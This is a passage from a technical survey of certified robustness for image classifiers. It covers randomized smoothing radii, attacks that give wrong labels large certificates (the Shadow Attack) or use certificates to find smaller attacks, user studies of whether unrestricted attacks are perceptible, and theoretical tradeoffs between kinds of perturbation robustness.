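The proof bounds how badly any classifier f that matches the observed p could behave. Adding δ to the image shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with a fraction p of the original copies on the correct side. After the shift, the fraction on that side falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, it falls from 99% to 91% for a change of norm 0.5 and to 63% for norm 1.0. It reaches 50% at norm 1.16, where the worst classifier's majority label can switch.

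This argument holds for any network, so smoothing works with large networks that IBP cannot handle. For the same reason, the radius cannot be any larger without more information about the network. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities gives a different label. An actual network may be more robust than this worst case and keep its label well beyond R, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

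In practice, nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a large number of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to 1.91. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a larger radius takes many more runs of the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still lists this extra computation as a drawback of the method.

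### How much a radius covers

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported these approximate results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An L2 radius of 1.16 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Adding the same amount t to all 150,528 numbers in the image produces an L2 change of 388t, so the radius covers a uniform change in brightness of 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. It covers large changes only if they are confined to very few pixels. Turning the first section's red pixel blue is an L2 change of 0.94, so the certificate covers this change to one pixel out of 50,176, but not to two.

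Adding more noise would not solve this. With p = 0.99, covering a uniform shift of ten grey levels would require σ = 6.5, or 6.5 times the full range of a pixel. The clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier had already dropped to 44% at σ = 1.

Recent results improve accuracy at a given radius far more than they change what a certificate guarantees. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3.0. The best older method in its comparison, from 2020, scores 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method also certifies images nearly ten times as fast, because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a local linear approximation of the network. This approximation is also a reason for some caution about the figures, since a bound computed on it is a proof about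 the network only if it accounts for the approximation error.

Even if all these certificates are sound, an L1 radius of 3.0 covers little of what an unrestricted attacker would want to do. On a CIFAR-10 image, it allows the attacker to turn two red pixels blue or change the brightness of the whole picture by a quarter of a grey level.

A certificate's guarantee also depends on the norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a rule for converting a certificate from one norm to another. For an image with d numbers, an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. The L2 radius of 1.16 on a 224 by 224 image guarantees resistance to L∞ changes of up to about 0.76/255, well below the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. In the other direction, an L∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, because changing a single number by more than that already exceeds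 the L∞ limit.

Researchers have adapted smoothing to certify robustness to rotations, translations and general semantic transformations, as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes. A certificate for an Lp ball does not cover these changes.

### A constant label can be the wrong one

A certificate applies to the input that the classifier received, which may differ from the original image. Suppose that the classifier receives x′ and certifies its label at radius r. If an attacker made x′ from an original x by a change smaller than r, then x lies inside the ball around x′, and the classifier gives both the same label. The certificate therefore protects against an attacker who has to stay within r. If the change was larger than r, x lies outside the ball, and the certificate provides no information about it.

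The proof does not involve the correct label in either case. A classifier that labels every possible image "dog" would qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius on all of them, including pictures of trucks, which it labels wrongly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues use a similar example to show that a certificate alone cannot establish whether a label is right or whether someone has tampered with the input.

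Research papers can easily obscure this point because certified accuracy counts only the images that the classifier gets right. Researchers know the correct labels of their test images and start from unaltered ones. Someone who runs the classifier on new images sees only a label and a radius, and doesn't know whether the label is correct or whether an attacker has already altered the image.

The two-input network shows how an attacker can exploit this. If the attacker darkens both inputs from 0.5 to 0.1, the score falls to −0.05 and the label becomes "cat". IBP certifies "cat" for any budget below 0.175, but it certified "dog" at the original input only for budgets below 0.1125. If people would still recognise a dog in the darker picture, the wrong label has a larger certified radius than the correct one had.

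### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack that does this to real classifiers. The Shadow Attack looks for an altered image that has a wrong label, has a large certified radius and still looks natural. It places no fixed limit on the size of the change δ. Instead it minimises

L(x + δ, ȳ) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s Dissim(δ),

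where ȳ is a wrong label, L measures how far the classifier is from certifying that label, and the λs set the strength of three penalties:

- **C** penalises the average change in each colour channel, so the picture as a whole does not become much brighter, darker or differently tinted.
- **TV**, short for total variation, penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, which keeps the alteration smooth.
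- **Dissim** penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts, so that the attack mostly lightens and darkens parts of the image without altering their hue.

A smooth patch of shade keeps all three penalties fairly low, although its Lp norm can be very large. One version of the attack changes all three colour channels by the same amount, which makes Dissim zero. Ghiasi and colleagues support the claim that the results look natural with example pictures, not with ratings from viewers.

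The loss L depends on the certificate. Against randomized smoothing, the attack creates 400 noisy copies of the altered image and lowers the average loss for the wrong label across them. If f assigns the wrong label to nearly every copy, p is high and the radius is large. The attack repeats this for different wrong labels and keeps the best result. The version of the attack with separate colour channels found a wrong label whenever the smoothed classifier did not abstain on the original image. The single-channel version succeeded 98.5% of the time.

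The table compares the average certified radius of unaltered images with that of attacked ones.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

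On CIFAR-10, the attacked images have larger radii at every noise level, though at σ = 1.00 the difference is small compared with the standard deviation across images, which is about 0.5. On ImageNet, the radii are about equal at σ = 0.25, and the attacked images have clearly smaller ones at 0.50 and 1.00. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images get larger radii on average across models and noise levels, but this is not true for ImageNet at σ = 0.50 and 1.00. One likely reason is that, to save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image.

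A label with a smaller radius is still certified. At σ = 1.00, attacked ImageNet images have an average radius of 0.64, and a system that accepted every image with a radius above 0.5 would accept many of them. In one example, the smoothed classifier labels a black swan "hook" and certifies this label with a large radius.

More recently, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues tried to get large radii on ImageNet with less visible changes. They report imperceptible changes that give an incorrect label a larger certified radius than the original label had.

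Adversarial training does not remove the problem either. Another team trained a smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. At σ = 0.50, this raised the average certified radius of unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 0.60. Shadow Attack images had an average radius of 0.65 on this classifier, the same as on the ordinary smoothed one.

### Wrong labels certified by CROWN-IBP

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. This attack minimises the same worst-case loss used in training, but for the wrong label. The paper's results table lists the attack's failure rates. The attack fails if an image keeps its correct label or gets a wrong label without a certificate, so subtracting the average failure rate from 100% gives the share of attacked images that got a wrong label with a certificate.

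| Networks | L∞ budget | Unaltered images with a correct, certified label | Attacked images with a wrong, certified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 small | 2/255 | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 8 large | 2/255 | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 9 small | 8/255 | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8 large | 8/255 | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In all four groups, the attack produced certificates for wrong labels more often than unaltered images received them for correct ones. The paper's text gives a success rate of "roughly 15%" at 2/255, which does not match its table.

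Some of these false certificates may not be due to the attack. At 8/255, the CROWN-IBP networks of Zhang, Chen and colleagues mislabelled between 45% and 55% of unaltered test images, depending on the training settings. Some of those wrong labels would presumably have been certified anyway. Ghiasi and colleagues do not report how many, so the last column overstates the attack's contribution by an unknown amount. With or without an attack, a user cannot tell from the certificate whether the label is right.

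When Ghiasi and colleagues kept the penalties but aimed only for a wrong label, and not also for a certificate, the failure rates were on average roughly 50% higher. Many images that fool a classifier sit close to a boundary between classes, where certificates are small or absent. The Shadow Attack continues past the boundary until the wrong label is secure.

### Using certificates to find smaller attacks

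An attacker can also use a certificate to guide the search for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a wrong label. The attack is not semantic, but it shows that misclassified inputs often lie just outside the certified ball.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker obtains the certified radius at the current image. The classifier gives every image within that radius the same label, so the attacker steps just beyond it, in the direction in which the classifier's confidence in its top label falls fastest. The second stage starts from a misclassified image, which has its own certified radius. Every image within that radius gets the same wrong label, so the attacker can move back towards the original by almost the full radius without losing the error, and repeat this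 until the radius becomes too small to help.

The results below are for smoothed classifiers. The last column shows how far the successful attacks typically went beyond the certified radius of the original image.

| Dataset and noise σ | Attack | Success rate | Median L2 change | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
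| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Certificate-guided | 96% | 1.26 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | PGD | 99% | 1.46 | 77% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Certificate-guided | 52% | 1.43 | 157% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | PGD | 91% | 3.42 | 188% |

For a certified radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the attack could typically find an error at a distance of about 1.6. The guided attack finds modestly smaller changes than PGD there, with similar success rates. On ImageNet, its median changes are much smaller than PGD's, but it fails far more often, and the medians include only successes. If it succeeds mainly on easier images, this comparison overstates its advantage. Comparing the methods image by image is fairer. At σ = 0.5, the guided attack found the smallest change of any method on 84% of the images where it succeeded. At σ = 1.0, the figure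 is 63% in the paper's table but 54% in its text.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep certificates secret. They should also withhold the class probabilities, because anyone who knows these and σ can calculate the radius. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue meant to support standards for general-purpose AI, accordingly lists exploiting certificates as a source of risk. Secrecy may slow an attacker who can only submit images, but it gives no protection against a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure privately.

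### No theorem is broken

None of these attacks invalidates the mathematics behind a certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues concede that a spoofed certificate is "still technically correct", since the altered image is surrounded by images with the same label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues state that their attack does not compromise any individual image's certificate. Defenders can fairly answer that they promised resistance inside a ball and that both attacks operate outside it.

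A certificate can also be false because of a mistake in the program that issues it. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found such a mistake in a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes. The program certified any input for which all the class scores were equal, even though such an input is on the boundary between classes. Using gradient descent on networks for CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, they found inputs with all scores at zero, which the program certified at any radius. The error was in the code, not the theorem, and they responded with a certifier whose correctness a computer has checked.

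Cullen, Montague and colleagues consider two further arguments on the defenders' behalf. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and the second is that certified classifiers are still research tools whose technical users know their limits. They reply that words such as "guarantee" encourage people to rely too much on certificates and neglect other safeguards, which would leave a system less secure than before. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with the marketing of privacy guarantees rather than with observations of people using certified classifiers. The first argument seems sound wherever something actually confines the attacker to the ball.

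Users can still misinterpret a certificate. They may take the radius for a confidence score, although the Shadow Attack gave wrong labels larger radii than correct ones on CIFAR-10. They may also treat a certificate as evidence that nobody has altered the image, when it rules out only label-changing alterations smaller than the radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal a user can act on, but even this signal is weak. The best CROWN-IBP network at 8/255 labels 46.0% of unaltered test images correctly but certifies the correct label for only 33.1%, so about 13% of these images have the right label and no certificate.

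## Do the attacks count if people can see the change?

A defender could object that unrestricted attacks are an unfair test. If a picture has obviously strange colours, someone may notice and discard it. And if a lemon has turned green, "lemon" may no longer be the right answer.

A visible change matters only if someone looks at the picture and would act on a suspicion, so whether an attack must be imperceptible depends on the attacker's situation. But a doubtful label is a problem in every test, because nobody can say the classifier made a mistake without an agreed right answer.

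### Which attackers have to hide the change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Must the change be invisible? |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with no detectable change | None found | Yes |
| A given picture, altered in any way that keeps its content | Someone posting compromising pictures of a particular person past an automated filter | No |
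| Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing a face-recognition camera and human guards | No, but it must not arouse suspicion |
| Anything that carries certain content | A spammer who puts an advertisement in an image | No |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | No |

A subtle change can help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or keep using it for longer. But if an invisible change doesn't work, the attacker can use a visible one instead. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

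They also showed that visible changes can easily defeat the L∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only background pixels, away from the strokes of the digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries. Anyone can see these changes, but the digits in the published examples remain readable.

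However, an attacker who doesn't need to hide may not need to manipulate an image. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker who can submit any picture can try unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong, and adversarial training makes this easier when it lowers clean accuracy. Visible semantic attacks therefore matter most when an attacker must get particular content past a classifier.

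### Testing whether people notice

Fazlija and colleagues tested in the SCOOTER study whether unrestricted attacks are as imperceptible as their inventors claimed. They attacked a ResNet-50 with L∞ adversarial training at 4/255, so an attacker would usually need more than a small pixel change. They ran six attacks on each of 2,966 ImageNet photographs. Three change colours, and the other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. Any wrong label counted as a success. The 17,796 attempts produced 6,924 adversarial images, a success rate of 39%.

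A separate group of online participants judged each attack. Recruits had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The 346 people whose answers counted each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further pictures served as attention checks.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not prove that there is none. The equivalence test assumes that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out. The researchers based this margin on how far the average rating of unaltered photographs moved when they recalculated it for random groups of 50 participants.

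| Attack | Success rate | Rating of attacked images | Rating of unaltered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing that test does not by itself show that the ratings differ, although Fazlija and colleagues write as if it did. Their conclusion still holds, because even the smallest gap in ratings is more than five times the test's margin.

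AdvPP, which mostly sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds, came closest, and it also made participants less sure about the unaltered photographs. The hue and saturation shift, the oldest and simplest of the six attacks, got a higher rating than every other attack except AdvPP, so newer methods did not always do better.

Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, which uses substitute networks instead of the target network. Its images were rated −0.52, about the same as AdvPP's, but only 108 of the 2,966 fooled the target.

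### What "modified" meant to the participants

These ratings show what changes people can detect when they are looking for them. The study's advertisement was headed "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could join a leaderboard for accurate answers. Someone scrolling through pictures online has much less reason to be suspicious.

The instructions also defined "modified" broadly enough to include social media filters, greyscale conversion and any unusual colouring, so a snapshot with a filter would have deserved a rating of −2. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a moderator would remove the picture or that the object in it is unrecognisable.

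Visible changes could still help a defender who screens images automatically. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from each colour attack, but to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. It rated 96% of the unaltered photographs positively. None of these attacks was designed to get past such a screen, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. A screen that followed these instructions would also reject many harmless pictures that had been edited with filters.

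### Success and visibility

The more successful of the seven attacks were generally easier to spot. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the lowest rating, while the substitute-based attack had the lowest success rate and, narrowly, the highest rating. The rank correlation between success rate and rating is about −0.9. Fazlija and colleagues write that the two do not correlate, which seems to conflict with their own figures, although seven attacks are a small sample.

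If this pattern holds, someone who wants to fool an adversarially trained network usually has to make a conspicuous change. That would help somewhat wherever a person checks the images. But Fazlija and colleagues did not repeat the ratings with images made to fool an undefended network, so it is unclear from their study how much of the visibility is due to the defence.

The success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because Fazlija and colleagues took the attack settings from the original papers, where they had mostly been tuned on undefended networks. Bhattad and colleagues reported that cAdv, with the same number of colour hints and protected regions, made an ordinary ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label 99.8% of the time. Against the robust network, it produced any wrong label only 30.8% of the time. Stronger settings might raise that figure, though they would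 probably make the colours even stranger.

The choice of photographs also favoured the defence. For each class, Fazlija and colleagues started with the five images that the network labelled correctly with the highest confidence, and kept about three that showed no sign of earlier editing. This avoids crediting an attack for images that the network nearly got wrong anyway, but a real attacker would want to start from those images.

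### Why earlier user studies looked better

Bhattad and colleagues had judged cAdv and their texture attack, tAdv, much more favourably. They showed online workers an attacked image next to an unaltered one for three seconds and asked which was realistic. If people cannot tell the difference, they should choose the attacked image half the time. The study used 598 workers, and at least ten judged each pair.

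| Attack | Largest pixel change, as a share of the range | How often workers chose the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard small-perturbation attacks | 0.05 | 50% to 51% |
| Standard attack with a larger budget | 0.21 to 0.35 | 33% to 36% |
| cAdv, three settings | 0.43 to 0.49 | 44% to 48% |
| tAdv, four settings | 0.20 to 0.32 | 41% to 43% |

This is good evidence that a large colour change can look far more natural than pixel noise of a similar or smaller size, but weaker evidence that people could not see the changes. The paper's text gives 47.6% for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv as average scores, but its tables show that these are the best results for each attack.

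Scores near 50% are also hard to interpret because of how Bhattad and colleagues paired the images. They used 600 different pairs per attack but only 200 attacked images and their 200 originals, so at least 400 pairs must have shown two different photographs. Workers seem to have chosen partly by subject. With one of the standard attacks, whose changes are nearly invisible, they chose the attacked image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 27% when it showed a photocopier. Such preferences can hide a real difference between altered and unaltered images.

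Other differences may explain why cAdv did so much worse in SCOOTER. Its images had to fool a robust network, which may have required larger changes, and participants could look for as long as they liked. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that attack papers may have picked flattering examples.

Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing image attacks in *How Real Is Real?* and found too little human evaluation. In the later study, they note that some papers, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, did not assess image quality at all, and that others, including the ColorFool paper, used only automated measures. Papers that used human raters usually left out safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants they needed.

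Automated measures were a poor substitute for human judgement. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people had found its images the easiest to recognise as modified.

### Do people still name the object correctly?

SCOOTER's participants did not have to identify what an image showed, so an image they rated "definitely modified" may still clearly show a dog. If it does, the attack has preserved the label, and a classifier that labels the image as something else has made a real error.

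Fazlija and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence, because they tested the attacked images on four ordinary networks that the attacks had not targeted. One of them, the transformer ViT-B/16, correctly labelled 99% of the unaltered photographs, 95% of the images from the hue and saturation shift, 92% of those from Natural Color Fool and 88% of those from cAdv. If a network with no special defence can still identify the object, the recolouring has presumably not destroyed what people use to recognise it. Most of the images that people rated as most obviously modified therefore seem to have kept their original labels.

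ACA's images are more doubtful. ViT-B/16 labelled only 35% of them correctly, and more than half fooled all four networks. This may be because the attack transfers well, but some of the images may be ones that people could not label either. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form.

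Researchers have collected direct evidence for other kinds of attack. The raters in the benchmark study by Kaufmann and colleagues could still recognise most of the distorted images. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Yang Song and colleagues had five people label each image that their attack had generated from scratch. All five agreed on roughly 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. Full agreement is a strict test, because if each person independently gives the expected answer 87% of the time, all five will do so for only about half of the images.

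### When colour is part of the answer

Cars and umbrellas come in many colours, so shape is usually enough to identify them. It is not always enough for classes that colour helps to tell apart, such as lemons and limes. Bhattad and colleagues noticed that classifiers link certain colours to certain classes. Relying on these links can therefore be a weakness when identifying a road or a car, but it is reasonable when identifying a lemon.

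Some of ImageNet's classes have a colour in their names, such as "black swan" and "red fox". Fazlija and colleagues illustrate their study with a photograph labelled "green lizard", on which all six attacks succeeded. Natural Color Fool's version has a strong red tint. A zoologist might still identify the species from its shape, but most people would hesitate to call a red animal a green lizard.

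Whether a recoloured object still fits its label also depends on which labels are available. ImageNet has a class for lemons but none for limes, so "lemon" may still be the best answer for a green lemon. It also has a class for Granny Smith apples, and a Granny Smith that has turned red no longer fits that label.

Whether such an image counts as an adversarial example depends on how much agreement among raters the researcher requires. Suppose ten people look at the green lemon, and five say "lemon", four say "lime" and one isn't sure. Under the definition that Fazlija and colleagues proposed, the image keeps its label because "lemon" is still the most common answer. The image would be ambiguous under a rule that requires two thirds of the raters to agree, and rejected under one that requires all of them to agree.

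Labels can be doubtful before anyone attacks an image. Fazlija and colleagues began with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and removed those that, according to a later relabelling, showed no ImageNet object or more than one. This left 39,394, so more than a fifth had no single correct label. The problem was worse in CATS4ML, a contest that collected difficult combinations of an image and a proposed label. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports that raters could neither confirm nor reject the label for 38.5% of the 10,668 entries under a 66% agreement rule.

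### How the 2018 challenge excluded doubtful images

Brown and colleagues designed their bird-or-bicycle contest to avoid such disputes. They chose two classes that don't depend on colour and that people can easily tell apart in almost any picture. At least three people would judge every image that an attacker submitted. An image was valid only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. A "definitely" answer also meant that the judge was confident no other judge would disagree.

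The object had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and had to be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a drawing. A defender who still found an image ambiguous could appeal to a review board. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also check the images the judges had rejected, in case a valid attack was among them.

These rules exclude many pictures that people would recognise at once, such as a bird partly behind a branch. This is only a small disadvantage for attackers, because one valid image is enough to break a defence and each team could submit up to ten images a day. The rules also help defenders a good deal, since an image that three people might interpret differently can't count against the model.

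The judges did not have to say whether a picture looked edited, so a bright blue sparrow would have been a valid attack if all the judges were certain it was a real bird.

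## Why does robustness to small perturbations not carry over?

Adversarially trained networks withstand some larger changes much better than ordinary networks do, but others hardly better at all. Researchers have several explanations, but the proofs mostly concern data or classifiers far simpler than photographs and deep networks. The explanations that concern real networks rest on measurements or are still partly guesswork.

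### What the training objective leaves open

Adversarial training penalises errors only inside the perturbation set. Suppose a linear classifier has weights whose absolute values add up to 1, and it labels an image correctly with a margin of 0.05. An L∞ attacker with a budget of ε can lower this margin by at most ε. At ε = 8/255, the margin is still at least about 0.019, so the label holds. This bound no longer guarantees the label if an attacker can change pixels by more than 0.05.

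Now suppose the attacker brightens or darkens the whole picture by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels out of 255. This changes the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the weights. If all the weights have the same sign, a shift in the harmful direction lowers the margin to −0.05 and the label flips. If the positive and negative weights cancel out, the margin doesn't change. A harmful shift flips the label when more than three quarters of the total absolute weight has the same sign.

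For this image, the two classifiers have the same worst-case margin at every L∞ budget, so no L∞ attack or certificate could distinguish them. The difference has to come from the training images. If both classes include bright and dark photographs, a classifier that relies on overall brightness makes mistakes on clean images, so training pushes the sum of the weights towards zero. If one class is usually brighter, brightness helps separate the classes, so training can leave the classifier relying on it.

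Two deep networks can behave identically inside the norm ball around every training image and differently outside those balls, so norm-bounded robustness doesn't guarantee anything about a recoloured image that lies outside them. This doesn't explain why L∞ training helps a good deal against small colour maps but hardly at all against unrestricted shifts in hue.

### When one kind of robustness rules out another

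In some settings, resisting one attack makes a classifier vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

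A single weak feature provides almost no information, but the sum of all the weak features can be very informative. For example, let d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.9, so η = 0.03. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier can use the sign of the strong feature or the sign of this sum.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ changes of 0.06 | Under L1 changes of 2 |
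|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of the sum from 300 to −300. The L1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2, which hardly affects the sum but is enough to turn the strong feature from 1 to −1.

Tramèr and Boneh conclude that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the L∞ and L1 attacks, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer. When the L∞ attacker alters an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones look exactly as they would for −1. The L1 attacker produces the same combination by altering an input labelled −1. The altered inputs are therefore statistically identical, even though their correct labels differ.

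A similar result holds for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features lie on a grid, moving the image by up to three pixels can put the strong feature in any of 49 places, where it is hard to tell from the weak ones. A classifier can ignore those places and rely on the remaining weak features, but then an L∞ attack defeats it. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks as the number of places grows.

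Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget large enough to move seven values across their full range. The spatial attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

| Training | L∞ | L1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
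| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | about 9% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | about 83% |

Training for L∞ robustness gives little or no protection against spatial attacks here, and vice versa. L∞ and L1 robustness overlap much more than in the artificial task, and the L1-trained network scores 53.4% under the L∞ attack. If L∞ and L1 robustness did not conflict, one network could in principle score 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. The best network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both attacks scored 61.1%, about five points lower, so the two kinds of robustness conflict on real photographs but are not mutually exclusive.

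The conflict is much sharper on MNIST. An L∞-trained network scored 91.1% under L∞ attack but 12.1% under L1 attack, slightly worse than the undefended network's 12.4%. The mechanism is visible in the L∞-trained network's first layer, which contained filters that respond only when a pixel is brighter than 0.3, the largest change to a pixel allowed in training. Most pixels in these images are completely black, so an L∞ attacker can't brighten them enough to trigger the filters, but an L1 or L2 attacker can brighten a few pixels well past the threshold.

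These filters also make the network look more robust than it is. Their gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to brighten. The network scored 78.1% under an L2 attack with PGD, but 14.0% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. The L2 resistance that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own MNIST network was misleading for the same reason, and Tramèr and Boneh note that their network is actually no more robust to L1 and L2 changes than an undefended one.

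Mixing two attacks can do more damage than either alone, as with Laidlaw and Feizi's colour maps. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker spend part of the budget on L∞ noise and the rest on a rotation and shift. This lowered the accuracy of their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, although each part was smaller than the network had faced in training. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. That fits their proof that, for linear classifiers, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one alone.

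None of these theorems is about colour. L∞ training improves resistance to small colour maps, so the two kinds of robustness are compatible at least when the colour maps are small.

### Why a larger ball is not the answer

A ball large enough to include recoloured images also includes the uniform grey picture described earlier, which shows nothing. Even a much smaller ball can include a picture of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, the same size as brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by about 12 grey levels. A classifier that is robust throughout a ball large enough to include the brighter goldfinch must therefore classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

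Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people give an image a different label. If some harmless change is larger than ε*, any ball large enough to cover it also includes an image whose label should change. When a classifier keeps its old label on such an image, Tramèr and colleagues call the error an invariance adversarial example, because the classifier is too insensitive rather than too sensitive.

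A different distance measure would help only if it placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because with one, a classifier could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples.

To see whether real defences have this problem, they altered images to change the label that people, rather than the classifier, would give. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then altered the original towards that image, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Forty people labelled the results. The last three columns of the table cover only the images that people labelled differently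 from the original, and give the share on which each network agreed with the new label.

| Budget | Images that people relabelled | Undefended network | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels changed | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The robust networks mostly kept an input's original label when people no longer gave it that label. Networks trained with larger L∞ budgets made this error more often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 made it more often than an undefended network.

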